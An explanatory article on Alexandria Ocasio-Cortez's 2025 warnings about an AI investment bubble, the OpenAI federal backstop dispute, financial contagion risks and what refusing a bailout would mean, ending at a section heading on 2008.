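# Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on AI industry concentration, bubble risk and bailouts

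## The OpenAI "backstop" dispute and the November 2025 hearing

At a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing on November 18, 2025, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat who sits on the committee, described investment in artificial intelligence as "a massive economic bubble" and told her colleagues not to bail out the AI companies if it burst. Two weeks earlier, a public dispute had begun over whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wanted the federal government to guarantee its borrowing.

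People on all sides of the dispute used several terms for public support interchangeably. A backstop is a government promise, made in advance, to cover some losses if a borrower or project fails. A loan guarantee is a backstop in which the government agrees to repay the lender if the borrower defaults. The lender carries less risk and so charges less interest, and the government may never have to pay anything. A tax credit cuts a company's taxes by a set share of what it spends on a favored purpose, so the Treasury gives up revenue even if the project does well. A bailout is public money or special lending that rescues a company, or its investors and creditors, once the company is failing.

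Some critics use "bailout" more broadly. Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, quoted by Common Dreams, wrote that month that Washington was "already bailing out the AI industry" through regulatory changes and public funds. Under the narrower definition, these measures are subsidies and government business, which can keep a company from needing a bailout.

### From OpenAI's letter to Warren's

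On October 27, 2025, Christopher Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lehane (2025) presented AI as a contest with China over electricity. He wrote that China added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51. He proposed a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year and many federal measures to reach it, including faster permits and a strategic reserve of copper and rare earths.

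The list included a tax break for data centers. Congress had created the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 to bring semiconductor factories to the United States. Lehane asked the White House to work with Congress to extend it to grid equipment, AI servers and AI data centers. He wrote that this would "de-risk early investment" and draw in private capital. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) put the credit at 35%. At that rate, a company that spent $1 billion on qualifying items would owe $350 million less in tax. Lehane did not estimate the cost to the Treasury, but he wrote that Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, had over $400 billion of investment planned for the next three years. If all of it qualified, which is unlikely, the credit would come to about $140 billion.

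Lehane also asked for grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, especially those facing Chinese competition in copper, aluminum, electrical steel and semiconductor inputs. He asked for the same help for makers of transformers and other grid parts that take years to arrive. OpenAI would have benefited indirectly, through quicker deliveries, but he did not request a guarantee on OpenAI's own debt.

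Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, came much closer to doing so on Wednesday, November 5, at a Wall Street Journal conference in California. She also complained there that people were not exuberant enough about AI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Says Bubble-Wary Market Needs More AI ‘Exuberance’* (2025). In the transcript in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm in suggesting federal government “backstop”* (2025), she lists banks, private equity and perhaps governments as sources of money for chips. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a subsidy, Friar spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She said it would lower the cost of borrowing and raise the loan-to-value ratio, the share of a purchase that a lender will fund. If a company wants $10 billion of chips and lenders will cover half, it has to find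 the other $5 billion itself. If a federal guarantee persuades the lenders to cover 80%, the company needs only $2 billion, and the public carries much of the risk on the $8 billion loan.

The interviewer asked, "So some federal backstop for chip investment?" Friar replied, "Exactly." The interviewer then asked whether anything tangible was in the works with the White House, and she said no.

She retracted the remark the same day. In a LinkedIn post quoted in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*, she wrote that the company was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that the word had "muddied the point".

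David Sacks, then President Trump's special adviser on AI and crypto, responded before OpenAI's chief executive did. On Thursday morning he posted on X, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." In the post, as quoted by The Blaze, he said the country had at least five companies building the most advanced models and "if one fails, others will take its place". Sacks offered help with permits and power generation instead, and acknowledged that probably nobody had been asking for a bailout.

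Sam Altman, the chief executive, followed with a long post. "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers," he wrote, as Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reported. PC Gamer also quoted him as saying, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail." He suggested that governments might build and own AI infrastructure themselves, provided that they also kept the gains. In a later post, which TelecomLive's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on loan guarantee controversy* covered, he defended federal support for domestic supply chains and manufacturing as separate from guarantees for OpenAI.

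Altman's denial is consistent with Lehane's letter. Altman ruled out guarantees for OpenAI's data centers, while Lehane had asked for guarantees for other companies and a tax credit for data centers. The denial did not cover the tax credit, so it did not mean that OpenAI wanted no federal help with the cost of its data centers. Bloomberg did not report on the credit until the day after Altman's first post.

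That same Friday, November 7, unnamed officials told Bloomberg that a backstop was not under consideration, according to *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). Neither their assurance nor Sacks's post was binding. Sacks had left the job by June 2026, when Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that Trump was hinting favorably at federal ownership stakes in AI companies.

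Democrats in Congress were not reassured. Punchbowl News' *House Dems prep AI warning to FSOC* (2025) reported that by November 14 Representative Bill Foster of Illinois was preparing a letter asking the Financial Stability Oversight Council to study a possible AI bubble. The council is a panel of federal regulators that watches for threats to the financial system. On November 18 Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks and Kratsios.

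In her letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, Warren called tax credits and loan guarantees important tools for critical industries. She objected to using them for a company that had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three dollars for every dollar it took in, while its executives and investors stood to keep any profit. She also wrote that OpenAI "may be pursuing a deliberate strategy" to tie itself so closely to the government and the wider economy that Washington would have to step in. The letter describes OpenAI's debts, complicated deals and lobbying, which are equally consistent with a deliberate strategy and with a company spending as fast as it can raise money.

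Warren described the tax credit accurately but went beyond her source on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government finance industries vital to national defense. She wrote that OpenAI had asked for guarantees or grants under the act to prop up its data center investments. Lehane had proposed using it to fund component makers and the reserve of raw materials.

Warren gave the two officials until December 1 to say what help they planned for AI companies, whether anyone at the White House had discussed a backstop with them, and whether officials had drawn up plans for one, "explicit or implicit". A backstop is implicit when the government has made no promise but lenders still expect it to rescue a borrower whose failure would do too much damage.

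### Ocasio-Cortez at the chatbot hearing

Ocasio-Cortez spoke on the day of Warren's letter, at a hearing on the risks and benefits of AI chatbots. The notice from the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, *Hearing on "Innovation with Integrity* (2025), lists the hearing for 2 p.m. on Tuesday, November 18. (Some outlets, including Brut in *AOC on the dangers of the U.S. investing in AI* (2025), date it a day late.) The witnesses were two psychiatrists, Marlynn Wei and John Torous, and Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford. Members had spent most of the session on suicide, children and the confidentiality of chats.

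Ocasio-Cortez spoke almost three hours into the recording, after a long break for votes. Rev's *Chatbot Congressional Hearing*, a full transcript, shows that she began with the suicides and cases of "AI psychosis" that witnesses had described. "AI psychosis" is a term for losing touch with reality while using a chatbot heavily, and Wei had told the panel that it is not a clinical diagnosis. Ocasio-Cortez wanted to know what was driving companies to leave their products open to such outcomes. Her answer was "an economic story about AI" alongside the psychological one.

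Ocasio-Cortez asked King whether companies had changed their privacy policies as they looked for more profit. King replied that they had changed them as they rolled out AI products, and agreed that this was related to their business model. Ocasio-Cortez then went further than King had, arguing that the extreme cases tracked the pressure on these companies to turn a profit "that they have not yet proven". Other testimony that afternoon gave her argument more support. King had told members earlier that general-purpose chatbots "are designed to maximize consumer engagement", and Wei had cited a finding that five out of six AI companions used guilt or emotional pressure on people who tried to end a conversation. Torous was more forgiving of the companies, which he thought wanted safer products but had few incentives or guidelines for the costly work of making them.

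Ocasio-Cortez then cited a Wall Street Journal headline from that morning about falling stocks and fears of an AI bubble, and contrasted it with President Trump's statements that the economy was booming. She said only seven technology companies were booming, naming Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta among them. By her account, they were responsible for at least 40% of the year's economic growth, and AI companies for 80% of the year's stock gains.

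She gave no source for these figures and used them inconsistently. She first attributed all US growth to the seven companies, then "at least 40%" of it, and a little later 40% of "stock growth". Economic growth is a rise in what the country produces, while stock growth is a rise in what investors will pay for shares, and either can happen without the other. Her general point, that a few companies account for much of both, does not depend on which version she meant.

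Investors accept such high spending, she said, because chief executives promise a return. In her only mention of OpenAI, she said its value rests on the expectation that it will work out how to make a profit, "and they haven't". That description fits OpenAI better than the four companies she had just listed, which all make large profits from their other businesses.

Ocasio-Cortez then argued that companies that need to justify their valuations have a reason to make people depend on their chatbots, and that dependent users confide in them. She asked King to confirm that HIPAA, the federal law that protects patients' medical information, does not cover what users confide, and King did. Ocasio-Cortez said this left people's "deepest fears, secrets, emotional content, relationships" open to mining for the sake of an "empty promise" of profit. King had testified that developers were already training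 their models on users' chats, but she described advertising based on those chats as something companies were still considering.

Ocasio-Cortez used the word "bubble" in her own voice only at this point. She feared that exposure to AI investment, meaning how much people and institutions would lose if it went bad, had spread widely through the American economy. "Depending on the exposure of that bubble", she said, the country could face threats to stability like those of 2008, when mortgage losses brought down banks and led Congress to approve a rescue. She did not predict a second 2008 or explain how losses on AI would spread from technology companies to everyone else.

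Ocasio-Cortez closed by addressing the other members. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts had used part of her time to attack House Republican leaders for trying to bar states from regulating AI, and Ocasio-Cortez recalled this as a comment on the level of AI lobbying in Congress. "Should this bubble pop, we should not be entertaining a bailout," she said. She argued that the government should not rescue these corporations while it was denying ordinary Americans healthcare and food assistance under SNAP, the federal program that helps poor households buy groceries. She added that losing this help was causing some of the mental crises that people were taking to chatbots.

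Nobody replied to Ocasio-Cortez, and the chairman called on the next member, who asked about children's attachment to chatbots. The witnesses included no economist, and nobody examined Ocasio-Cortez's figures or her comparison with 2008. Common Dreams reported her remarks about a bubble and a bailout but left out her argument about personal data, which had taken up much of her speaking time.

Ocasio-Cortez did not mention Friar, a backstop, loan guarantees, Lehane's letter or the tax credit. The dispute explains why people in Washington were thinking about a bailout that month. She may have had the dispute in mind too, but she did not give it as a reason. She also took no position on the support that OpenAI had actually requested. She rejected a rescue after a crash, and Quartz noted that she and the White House agreed on this. But Sacks was talking about the failure of one company whose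 rivals would take over its work, while she was talking about a collapse in which the rivals might fail too.

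## How a few AI companies could endanger the wider economy

Ocasio-Cortez's remarks imply a chain of events that could spread losses at AI companies to people who have nothing to do with AI. In this chain, a few companies drive economic growth and share prices, and savers and lenders are exposed to them. If the profits those companies have promised fail to come, the losses spread as households spend less and lenders pull back. This assumes a bubble, meaning a rise in prices and investment beyond what later earnings can support. Nobody can prove that there is a bubble until it bursts, because those earnings are not yet known.

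### Growth, share prices and savers

Her claim that a few companies account for much of US growth has decent support. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were set to spend around $400 billion on AI in 2025, mostly on data centers, according to Rebalance360. Some were spending about half their cash flow on construction. To cover that $400 billion, every iPhone user would have to pay more than $250, which the investor Paul Kedrosky said was "not going to happen". The comparison is a little unfair, since businesses buy AI too and a data center earns money for more than one year.

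Quartz cited a JP Morgan analysis that credited AI spending with adding 1.1% to US economic output. If the economy grows by 2% to 3% a year, 1.1 points is 37% to 55% of that growth, so her figure of "at least 40%" was reasonable. It may overstate what the country would lose, because many of the chips and servers come from abroad, and imports do not count as American output.

Market concentration, here the share of stock market value and investment that comes from a few companies, affects people who never chose to buy an AI company's shares. Most of them own shares through index funds, which buy every company in an index in proportion to its market value. As a few companies grow, they make up a larger share of each saver's investment. On the day of the chatbot hearing, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission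 to investigate this exposure. In his office's *Congressman Subramanyam Calls For Investigation to Assess and Prepare For Impacts* (2025), he warned that a crash could devastate the retirement accounts of working families.

Suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, that AI-linked shares make up 40% of an index and lose half their value while all other shares hold steady. The index falls 20% (40% × 50%), and a $100,000 retirement account that tracks it loses $20,000. In a real crash, the other shares would probably fall too. If they lost 10%, the index would fall 26%.

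The saver still has the same wages, but may put off buying a car. Suppose households spend three cents less a year for every dollar of wealth they lose. The saver would then spend $600 less a year. If share values across the country fell by $10 trillion, spending would drop by $300 billion a year, about 1% of the US economy. Some workers would lose their jobs and cut their own spending. The effect would be weaker if most of the losses fell on rich households, which own most of the shares and can more easily keep spending.

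A crash would also stop much of the construction. Ocasio-Cortez did not mention this, but it follows from her point about growth. If AI investment is holding the economy up, the economy suffers when companies stop investing, even if savers keep spending as before. Four companies' spending of $400 billion a year is larger than the $300 billion cut in the illustration. Part of that money goes overseas, but some of it pays local builders and electricians.

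### The "empty promise" of profit

At the hearing, Ocasio-Cortez called the industry's future profits an "empty promise". OpenAI is the natural test of that claim because it has no older business to rely on if those profits don't come.

In January 2026 Elizabeth Warren wrote to Sam Altman about OpenAI's finances. According to Warren (2026), OpenAI projected revenue of $30 billion in 2026 and $60 billion in 2027, with a loss of $40 billion in 2027 and no profit until 2030. Its annualized revenue, which is revenue from a recent month or so scaled up to a full year, had reached $20 billion in 2025. Warren called the company's recent growth impressive.

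Warren cited an estimate that OpenAI lost $11.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025, on top of the $13.5 billion it had lost in the first half. The total of $25 billion in nine months is more than a full year of revenue at the pace it reached in 2025. The company expected to burn over $140 billion between 2024 and 2029. It forecast that its losses would remain very large but shrink relative to revenue, from more than three dollars for every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 to about 67 cents in 2027.

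"Unproven" fits the figures better than "empty", which is too strong. Customers are paying OpenAI a great deal of money, and the company never promised to be profitable by now. Ocasio-Cortez said something close to "unproven" earlier in the same speech.

OpenAI's spending commitments are another worry for investors. Warren put them at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year, almost nine times the annualized revenue the company reached in 2025. She calculated that its revenue could fall up to $300 billion short of these commitments. She assumed revenue of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years, for a total of $1.1 trillion.

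The sum leaves out revenue for 2026 and 2027. Adding OpenAI's projections for those years brings revenue to $1.19 trillion and cuts the gap to $210 billion. But this omission matters less than Warren's assumption that all revenue is available for these commitments, because OpenAI also has to pay its staff and other costs. The true gap could be much larger than $300 billion, unless revenue grows faster than she assumed or OpenAI cancels some of the contracts.

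Warren gave figures for the whole industry in an April 2026 speech, which the Senate Banking Committee published as *Warren Remarks at Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Event Highlighting Economic and Financial Risks* (2026). She said that AI companies would need roughly $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to justify their investments, and that they had earned $20 billion in 2025, about 1% of that. The $20 billion looks too low, because three months earlier she had given the same figure as the annualized revenue of OpenAI alone. Even so, the $60 billion that OpenAI projected for 2027 would be only 3% of $2 trillion, and the rest of the industry would have to earn an enormous amount to close the gap by 2030.

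### Debt, private credit and circular deals

Warren's January letter explains who would lose money if OpenAI could not pay. OpenAI itself carries comparatively little debt, but its partners, including Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for it. If OpenAI missed its payments, these partners would lose money first, because they would still have to repay their loans without a paying tenant for the data centers, and their lenders would lose money next.

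Some of those lenders are private credit funds, which collect money from investors such as pension funds and insurers and lend it directly to companies, outside the banking system and with less disclosure. In her April speech, Warren said that AI companies were turning to these funds, and that big banks were lending to both the companies and the funds. A bank could therefore have more exposure to AI than its list of borrowers shows. She also accused the Trump administration of trying to put such products into Americans' retirement accounts, which would pass more of the risk to savers.

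Warren said the arrangement "deliberately obscures" where the losses would fall. She offered no evidence of intent, and companies may borrow from private funds simply because these often lend faster and on more flexible terms. Intended or not, the obscurity is dangerous because in a crisis, a lender that cannot tell which borrowers are sound may stop lending to all of them.

Deals in which suppliers fund their own customers add another difficulty. The allegation, as The Washington Times (2025) described it, is that companies are creating "artificial demand or revenue by investing in one another". In September 2025, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a partnership in which OpenAI would buy at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from Nvidia, and Nvidia would gradually invest $100 billion in OpenAI. If Nvidia invests $10 billion and OpenAI spends all of it on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia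 reports $10 billion of sales. Investors who see rising sales may then bid up Nvidia's shares, although no money has come from outside the two companies.

OpenAI can use the chips in this example to serve paying customers. Manufacturers have long helped customers buy their products, and there is nothing wrong with that if the customer goes on to earn enough. If the customer fails, the supplier loses both its investment and its future sales. Other companies may be relying on the same money. OpenAI had promised Oracle $300 billion for cloud computing, and Warren cited doubts that it could pay if Nvidia's investment fell through. OpenAI had also promised $250 billion to Microsoft, which owned about 27% of OpenAI and so was also both an investor in OpenAI and a supplier to it.

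### 2000 and 2008

The dot-com crash destroyed a great deal of wealth without bringing down the banks. According to Duke University, the NASDAQ, a stock index with many technology companies, fell by 76% from March 2000, wiping out more than $5 trillion by 2002. More than half of the listed dot-com companies went bankrupt or disappeared, and roughly 300,000 technology workers lost their jobs. The recession that followed was milder than the one after 2008, when, by Warren's account, nearly $20 trillion in household wealth vanished and millions lost their jobs and homes.

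The size of the losses explains only part of this. Someone who owned $100 of NASDAQ shares in March 2000 ended up with $24. That person was poorer, but owed nothing and had no need to sell anything else. (Telecom companies had borrowed heavily to lay cables, and many defaulted, but the banks could absorb it.)

A bank might hold $100 of mortgages, funded with $95 of borrowed money and $5 from its owners. If the mortgages lose 6% of their value, the bank owes more than it owns. Its lenders know this and try to withdraw their money before it happens. To repay them, the bank sells assets quickly, which pushes down the price of similar assets at other banks. It also stops lending, even to businesses that have nothing to do with housing. A small loss on mortgages can therefore do more damage than a huge loss on shares.

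AI finance in 2025 looked more like 2000, but safer in one respect, because the biggest spenders were profitable companies that paid for much of their construction with cash from their other businesses. Shareholders would bear the first losses if the investments went badly. But borrowing was growing. Rebalance360 reported that Meta and Oracle were using private equity and debt to preserve their cash, and the loans to OpenAI's partners exposed lenders directly to losses.

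Warren called the parallels with 2008 "striking", and she has a good case about the links between banks and less regulated lenders. But she did not show that the debts are large enough, or that banks hold enough of them, to threaten the banking system. American households owed roughly $10 trillion on their homes in 2008, about a hundred times what OpenAI's partners had borrowed by late 2025, though the AI industry as a whole owes more than those partners do. Private credit funds are also less vulnerable than banks to panicked withdrawals, because their investors usually agree to leave their money in for years.

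She also cited unnamed analysts who put the AI bubble at 17 times the size of the dot-com bubble and four times the size of the housing bubble. Neither ratio measures the harm a crash would do, which depends heavily on who has borrowed.

Ocasio-Cortez's version holds up better than Warren's because she made it conditional, speaking of "2008-style threats" depending on the exposure. A crash like that of 2000 requires only a fall in share prices and investment, while one like 2008 requires losses big enough to stop banks from lending. The known debts make a 2008-style crash possible, but one like 2000 is considerably more plausible.

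### Whether there is a bubble

Companies can be overvalued even when the technology they make is very useful. If a company's share price is justified only by earnings of $100 billion a year, and it ends up earning $50 billion, its shares were far too expensive even though the company is a great success. Customers may also get most of the technology's benefit. If several companies sell similar models and compete on price, customers save money while the companies struggle to recover what they spent.

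Dan Gardner, who runs the digital agency Code & Theory, said of AI that "it is a bubble, and it's not a bubble" (Fortune, 2025). He meant that investors would waste a tremendous amount of capital on something real. The internet is the usual precedent. Duke University noted that dot-com investors paid for more than 80 million miles of fiber optic cable, which rarely made money for them but later made internet access much cheaper. AI investors may leave less behind, because chips go out of date in years, while cable can last for decades. The buildings and power lines should hold their value better than the chips.

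Others deny that there is a bubble. Michigan Public (2025) quoted Ben Horowitz, a prominent Silicon Valley investor with money in AI companies, who thought it "quite absurd" to expect a shortage of demand in five years. Horowitz also argued that prices were reasonable relative to growth. This is a sound way to judge a share, because a company whose profits will triple is worth more than one whose profits will stay flat. Mary Callahan Erdoes of JPMorgan Chase called the idea of a bubble "crazy" because she expected AI to transform how companies operate. Horowitz's argument is stronger, as a transformation does not guarantee profits for the companies that finance it. OpenAI's revenue growth in 2025 supports his view of demand, but it doesn't show whether customers will ever pay enough to cover the costs.

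By June 2026 the argument had shifted from whether AI works to what it costs. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reported that autonomous agents had made the early doubts about the technology look outdated, but that companies were finding AI "ruinously expensive" when they used it for everything. In October Jacobin's *Wall Street Is Getting Very Nervous About AI* (2026) reported that investors, bond traders and insurers were protecting themselves against a crash, and took this as proof that the industry's finances are unsound. This shows only that they are worried, because people often insure against things that never happen, and those selling the protection are betting that a crash won't come.

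Members of Congress have mostly been less certain than Ocasio-Cortez. Business Insider's *The AI bubble debate is slowly making its way to Washington* (2025), published eleven days after the hearing, reported that many lawmakers were unsure whether there was a bubble. Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said, "If I knew that, I'd be in a different line of work." Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told the publication that "of course" there would be uncertainty and economic challenges, but that America had to win the race with China. He did not rule out a bubble, but he thought the race was worth the risk.

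Subramanyam wanted regulators to find out whether there was a bubble. He leaned toward believing there was, and noted that Altman and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, had both said so. In April 2026, Warren said, "I know a bubble when I see one," while granting that AI has "enormous potential".

### Financial risk and the fear of catastrophe

In September 2026 the debate in Washington turned to the much larger danger of human extinction. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Some of his former colleagues publicly agreed. Within days Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were calling for a slowdown.

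Ocasio-Cortez regards the fear of evil AI robots as a distraction from the industry's dangerous financial speculation and corruption, Grasaas-Stavenes (2026) reported in *Langer ut mot KI-gambling* for the Norwegian newspaper Klassekampen. She also warned that the technology oligarchs behind this doomsday story would leave ordinary people to pay if the bubble burst. She had already given that warning at a House hearing in November 2025, but her claim about distraction is new, since she said nothing about catastrophic risk at the hearing.

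Other writers on the left made similar arguments. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, a "highly convenient" subject for AI executives who would rather not discuss existing harms. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the companies might want a slowdown because they were spending money so quickly. They noted that Altman had put off selling OpenAI's shares to the public that year and had given safety as the reason. A company with weak finances might well prefer to give that reason, but a company sincerely worried about safety would give it too.

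Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator who sponsored the data center moratorium bill with her, treats the danger to humanity as real. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he said in September 2026 he would soon introduce legislation "to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence altogether". (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities.) In July, Marx (2026), in *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, had praised Ocasio-Cortez for listening to experts and criticized Sanders for repeating the industry's exaggerations. Marx argued from the view that chatbots are "autocomplete on steroids" and cannot transform the economy. That view was already out of date, because AI agents were by then doing long programming jobs on their own.

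Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez differ over what to expect from the industry. Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on the stock of large AI companies, so that the public shares in the wealth he thinks they will create. If Ocasio-Cortez is right about the bubble, there will be much less wealth to share.

But the two risks do not exclude each other, because investors can overpay for a technology that is also dangerous. Share prices could collapse, and a surviving company could still build a harmful system a few years later. A crash might increase the danger if companies short of money cut their safety work first. Ocasio-Cortez seems to accept some of this in her legislation. Her House version of the moratorium would last until Congress deals with AI's "economic, environmental, and safety impacts", according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*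 (2026).

Her suspicion about motives also fits some people better than others. Altman and Amodei have obvious financial interests, but Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity when he left, as Solender reported, and many safety researchers work at universities and nonprofits and have no stake in any AI company's share price. If the warnings were meant to raise share prices, they weren't working, because AI stocks fell during those same days, as Lennard acknowledged.

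Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action after Coxon's post, and their focus on extinction took time they could have spent on private credit. But the House had only four days left in session before the election, and Republican leaders gave no sign of treating the warnings as pressing. The AI measure Speaker Mike Johnson planned to bring to the floor was a narrow bill about data centers.

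## What refusing a bailout would mean

At the November 2025 hearing, Ocasio-Cortez asked Congress not to rescue "these corporations" if the bubble burst. Quartz called her the first prominent Democrat to publicly oppose a bailout. But her statement covers few of the many ways a government can help an industry before any company fails.

### Support before a failure and rescue after it

The main forms of support differ in when the public pays and what it gets in return.

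| Form of support | When the public pays | What the public gets | Under her statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | While companies build, whether or not they ever profit | No direct return | Open |
| Government contract | When the government buys | A product or service | Open |
| Purchase of shares | At the purchase | A part of any profit | Open for a healthy company, ruled out for a failing one |
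| Loan guarantee | If the borrower defaults | A fee, if the government charges one | Open when the government makes the promise |
| Emergency money for a failing AI company | After the failure | Interest or shares, if the government insists on them | Ruled out |
| Emergency loans to banks and funds that lost money on AI | During the panic | Interest | Unclear |

Her position on banks and funds is unclear because "these corporations" meant the AI companies, while much of the 2008 rescue went to banks.

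A loan guarantee makes support hard to distinguish from rescue. The government makes the promise while the borrower is healthy and pays once the borrower has failed. By then the contract requires it to pay, so a lawmaker who wants to prevent that payment has to oppose the guarantee at the start.

Suppose a company borrows $10 billion to build a data center, and the lender would charge 9% a year without a government guarantee but 5% with one. The guarantee would save the company $400 million a year. If the company had a one-in-ten chance of defaulting over the life of the loan, and the government could then recover half the money by selling the buildings and chips, taxpayers would face a 10% chance of losing $5 billion, an expected cost of $500 million.

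If the loan runs for five years, the borrower saves $2 billion, four times the expected cost to taxpayers. The guarantee is less of a bargain than it looks, because it only moves risk from lenders to the public. Lenders charge more than their average loss because defaults tend to come in bad years, when losses hurt most. Twenty such loans would have an expected cost of $10 billion. But if all twenty borrowers relied on the same demand for AI, they could all default in the same crash, and taxpayers would lose $100 billion just as tax revenue was falling. The government could charge a fee for carrying the risk, though a higher fee makes the guarantee less useful to the borrower.

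Private companies can offer guarantees too. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*, reported that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI campus in Ohio, plus $350 billion in chip financing. At the odds in the illustration, the guarantee would have an expected cost of $12.5 billion. Nvidia's shareholders would bear that cost, so it would not be a bailout. But Nvidia would have to pay just when a big customer had stopped buying its chips, so OpenAI's failure could cause Nvidia to fail too.

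Share purchases at least let the public gain if the companies do well. President Trump was considering them by November 2026, according to Kyrylenko's *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (2026). Kyrylenko objected from the right that they would concentrate power in Washington. OpenAI had proposed giving the government a multibillion-dollar stake, according to *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign letter from The People United, a political action committee. Owning shares also gives the government another reason to rescue a company later, because its own money is at risk.

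### The AI Now Institute's claim that a bailout has begun

Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, who lead the AI Now Institute, wrote in November 2025 that a bailout had already begun. They pointed to long-term federal contracts as "exactly what these firms will need if the private market for AI dips", Common Dreams reported. AI Now Institute's *Did Sam Altman Accidentally Admit That the AI Bubble Is Here* quotes Kak as saying that the government was "almost committing to underwrite this market no matter what".

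In June 2026, West gave the Senate Banking Committee a fuller list of federal support for AI (*Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, West, 2026). It included a federally backed $1 billion loan to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centers, and $1 billion of AI funding in the previous year's tax and spending law. It also included federal land for data centers, partnerships that open national laboratories' genomic data to commercial use, and government help in selling AI abroad. West argued that despite the uproar over a backstop, the companies "are quietly getting what they asked for".

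Little of this fits the AI Now Institute's own definition. *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* defines a bailout as support for a company or industry "to prevent its collapse". Microsoft was nowhere near collapse when the government backed the Three Mile Island loan, and the borrower was Constellation, the plant's owner. The two items with a price total $2 billion, less than 0.3% of the roughly $700 billion that West says four technology companies expected to spend in 2026. The land, data and export help are harder to price and could be worth much more.

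The point about contracts is stronger, because if private demand fell by half and federal agencies kept buying, their contracts would keep some companies alive even if Congress refused every bailout. That is a reason to watch what the government pays and whether it needs what it buys. But the word "bailout" becomes less useful as critics apply it more broadly. *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, November 2026) uses it for a bill on permits.

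*The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* (Dayen, 2026) describes something closer to an automatic rescue. Private credit funds own many AI-related loans, and many of their parent companies also own life insurers, which Dayen calls dumping grounds for bad loans. If such an insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders, up to limits that vary by state. The funds collect the money from other insurers, and many states let those insurers deduct part of their payments from their taxes. This protects retirees with annuities, and Ocasio-Cortez seems unlikely to oppose it. It also means that whoever sold the insurer a bad loan has passed the loss to someone else.

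### Fairness and moral hazard

Ocasio-Cortez argued that a bailout would be unfair to people losing healthcare and food assistance. She had been fighting over both for weeks. On October 30, 2025, her office announced a letter about the administration's directive to let SNAP benefits lapse for three million New Yorkers during the government shutdown. On November 13, five days before the hearing, she attacked a funding bill for not extending Affordable Care Act health insurance subsidies, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Denounces Republican Funding Bill on House Floor* (2025). SNAP payments had resumed by the hearing, but Congress had made lasting cuts to the program that summer.

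This argument is about priorities, so it would hold even if a bailout cost little. A government that finds billions for investors within days, after telling poor families it cannot afford their groceries, shows that it puts investors first. But refusing a bailout would not send the money to SNAP, because Congress can fund both or neither. A rescue that prevented a deep recession would also keep some people from needing food aid. Her argument is therefore strongest against a rescue that mainly protects investors, and weaker against one that protects jobs.

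Moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the losses, is a separate argument. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for a project that has an even chance of bringing in $16 billion or $2 billion. The average is $9 billion, less than the loan, so a careful lender would refuse. If the lender expects taxpayers to cover its losses, it will lend anyway. Ignoring interest, the shareholders then gain $6 billion in the good case and lose nothing in the bad one, while taxpayers lose $8 billion in the bad case. On average, the shareholders gain $3 billion and taxpayers lose $4 billion.

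Ocasio-Cortez did not make this argument at the hearing. She said that pressure to justify high valuations led companies to take risks with their users, but not that they were counting on a rescue. Elizabeth Warren came closer when she suggested that OpenAI might be entangling itself with the government on purpose. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, made the argument outright in an October 2026 House resolution, writing that propping up industries without accountability or reform "creates incentives for excessive risk-taking".

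Moral hazard explains only part of a boom. Investors in the 1990s had no prospect of a rescue, but they still paid for far too much cable because they expected to get rich. Firmly refusing a bailout would make lenders more careful, but people could still be wrong about AI.

### The 2008 rescues

The main objection to a promise like hers is that keeping it could do great harm and lenders may not believe it anyway. The events of 2008 support both points.

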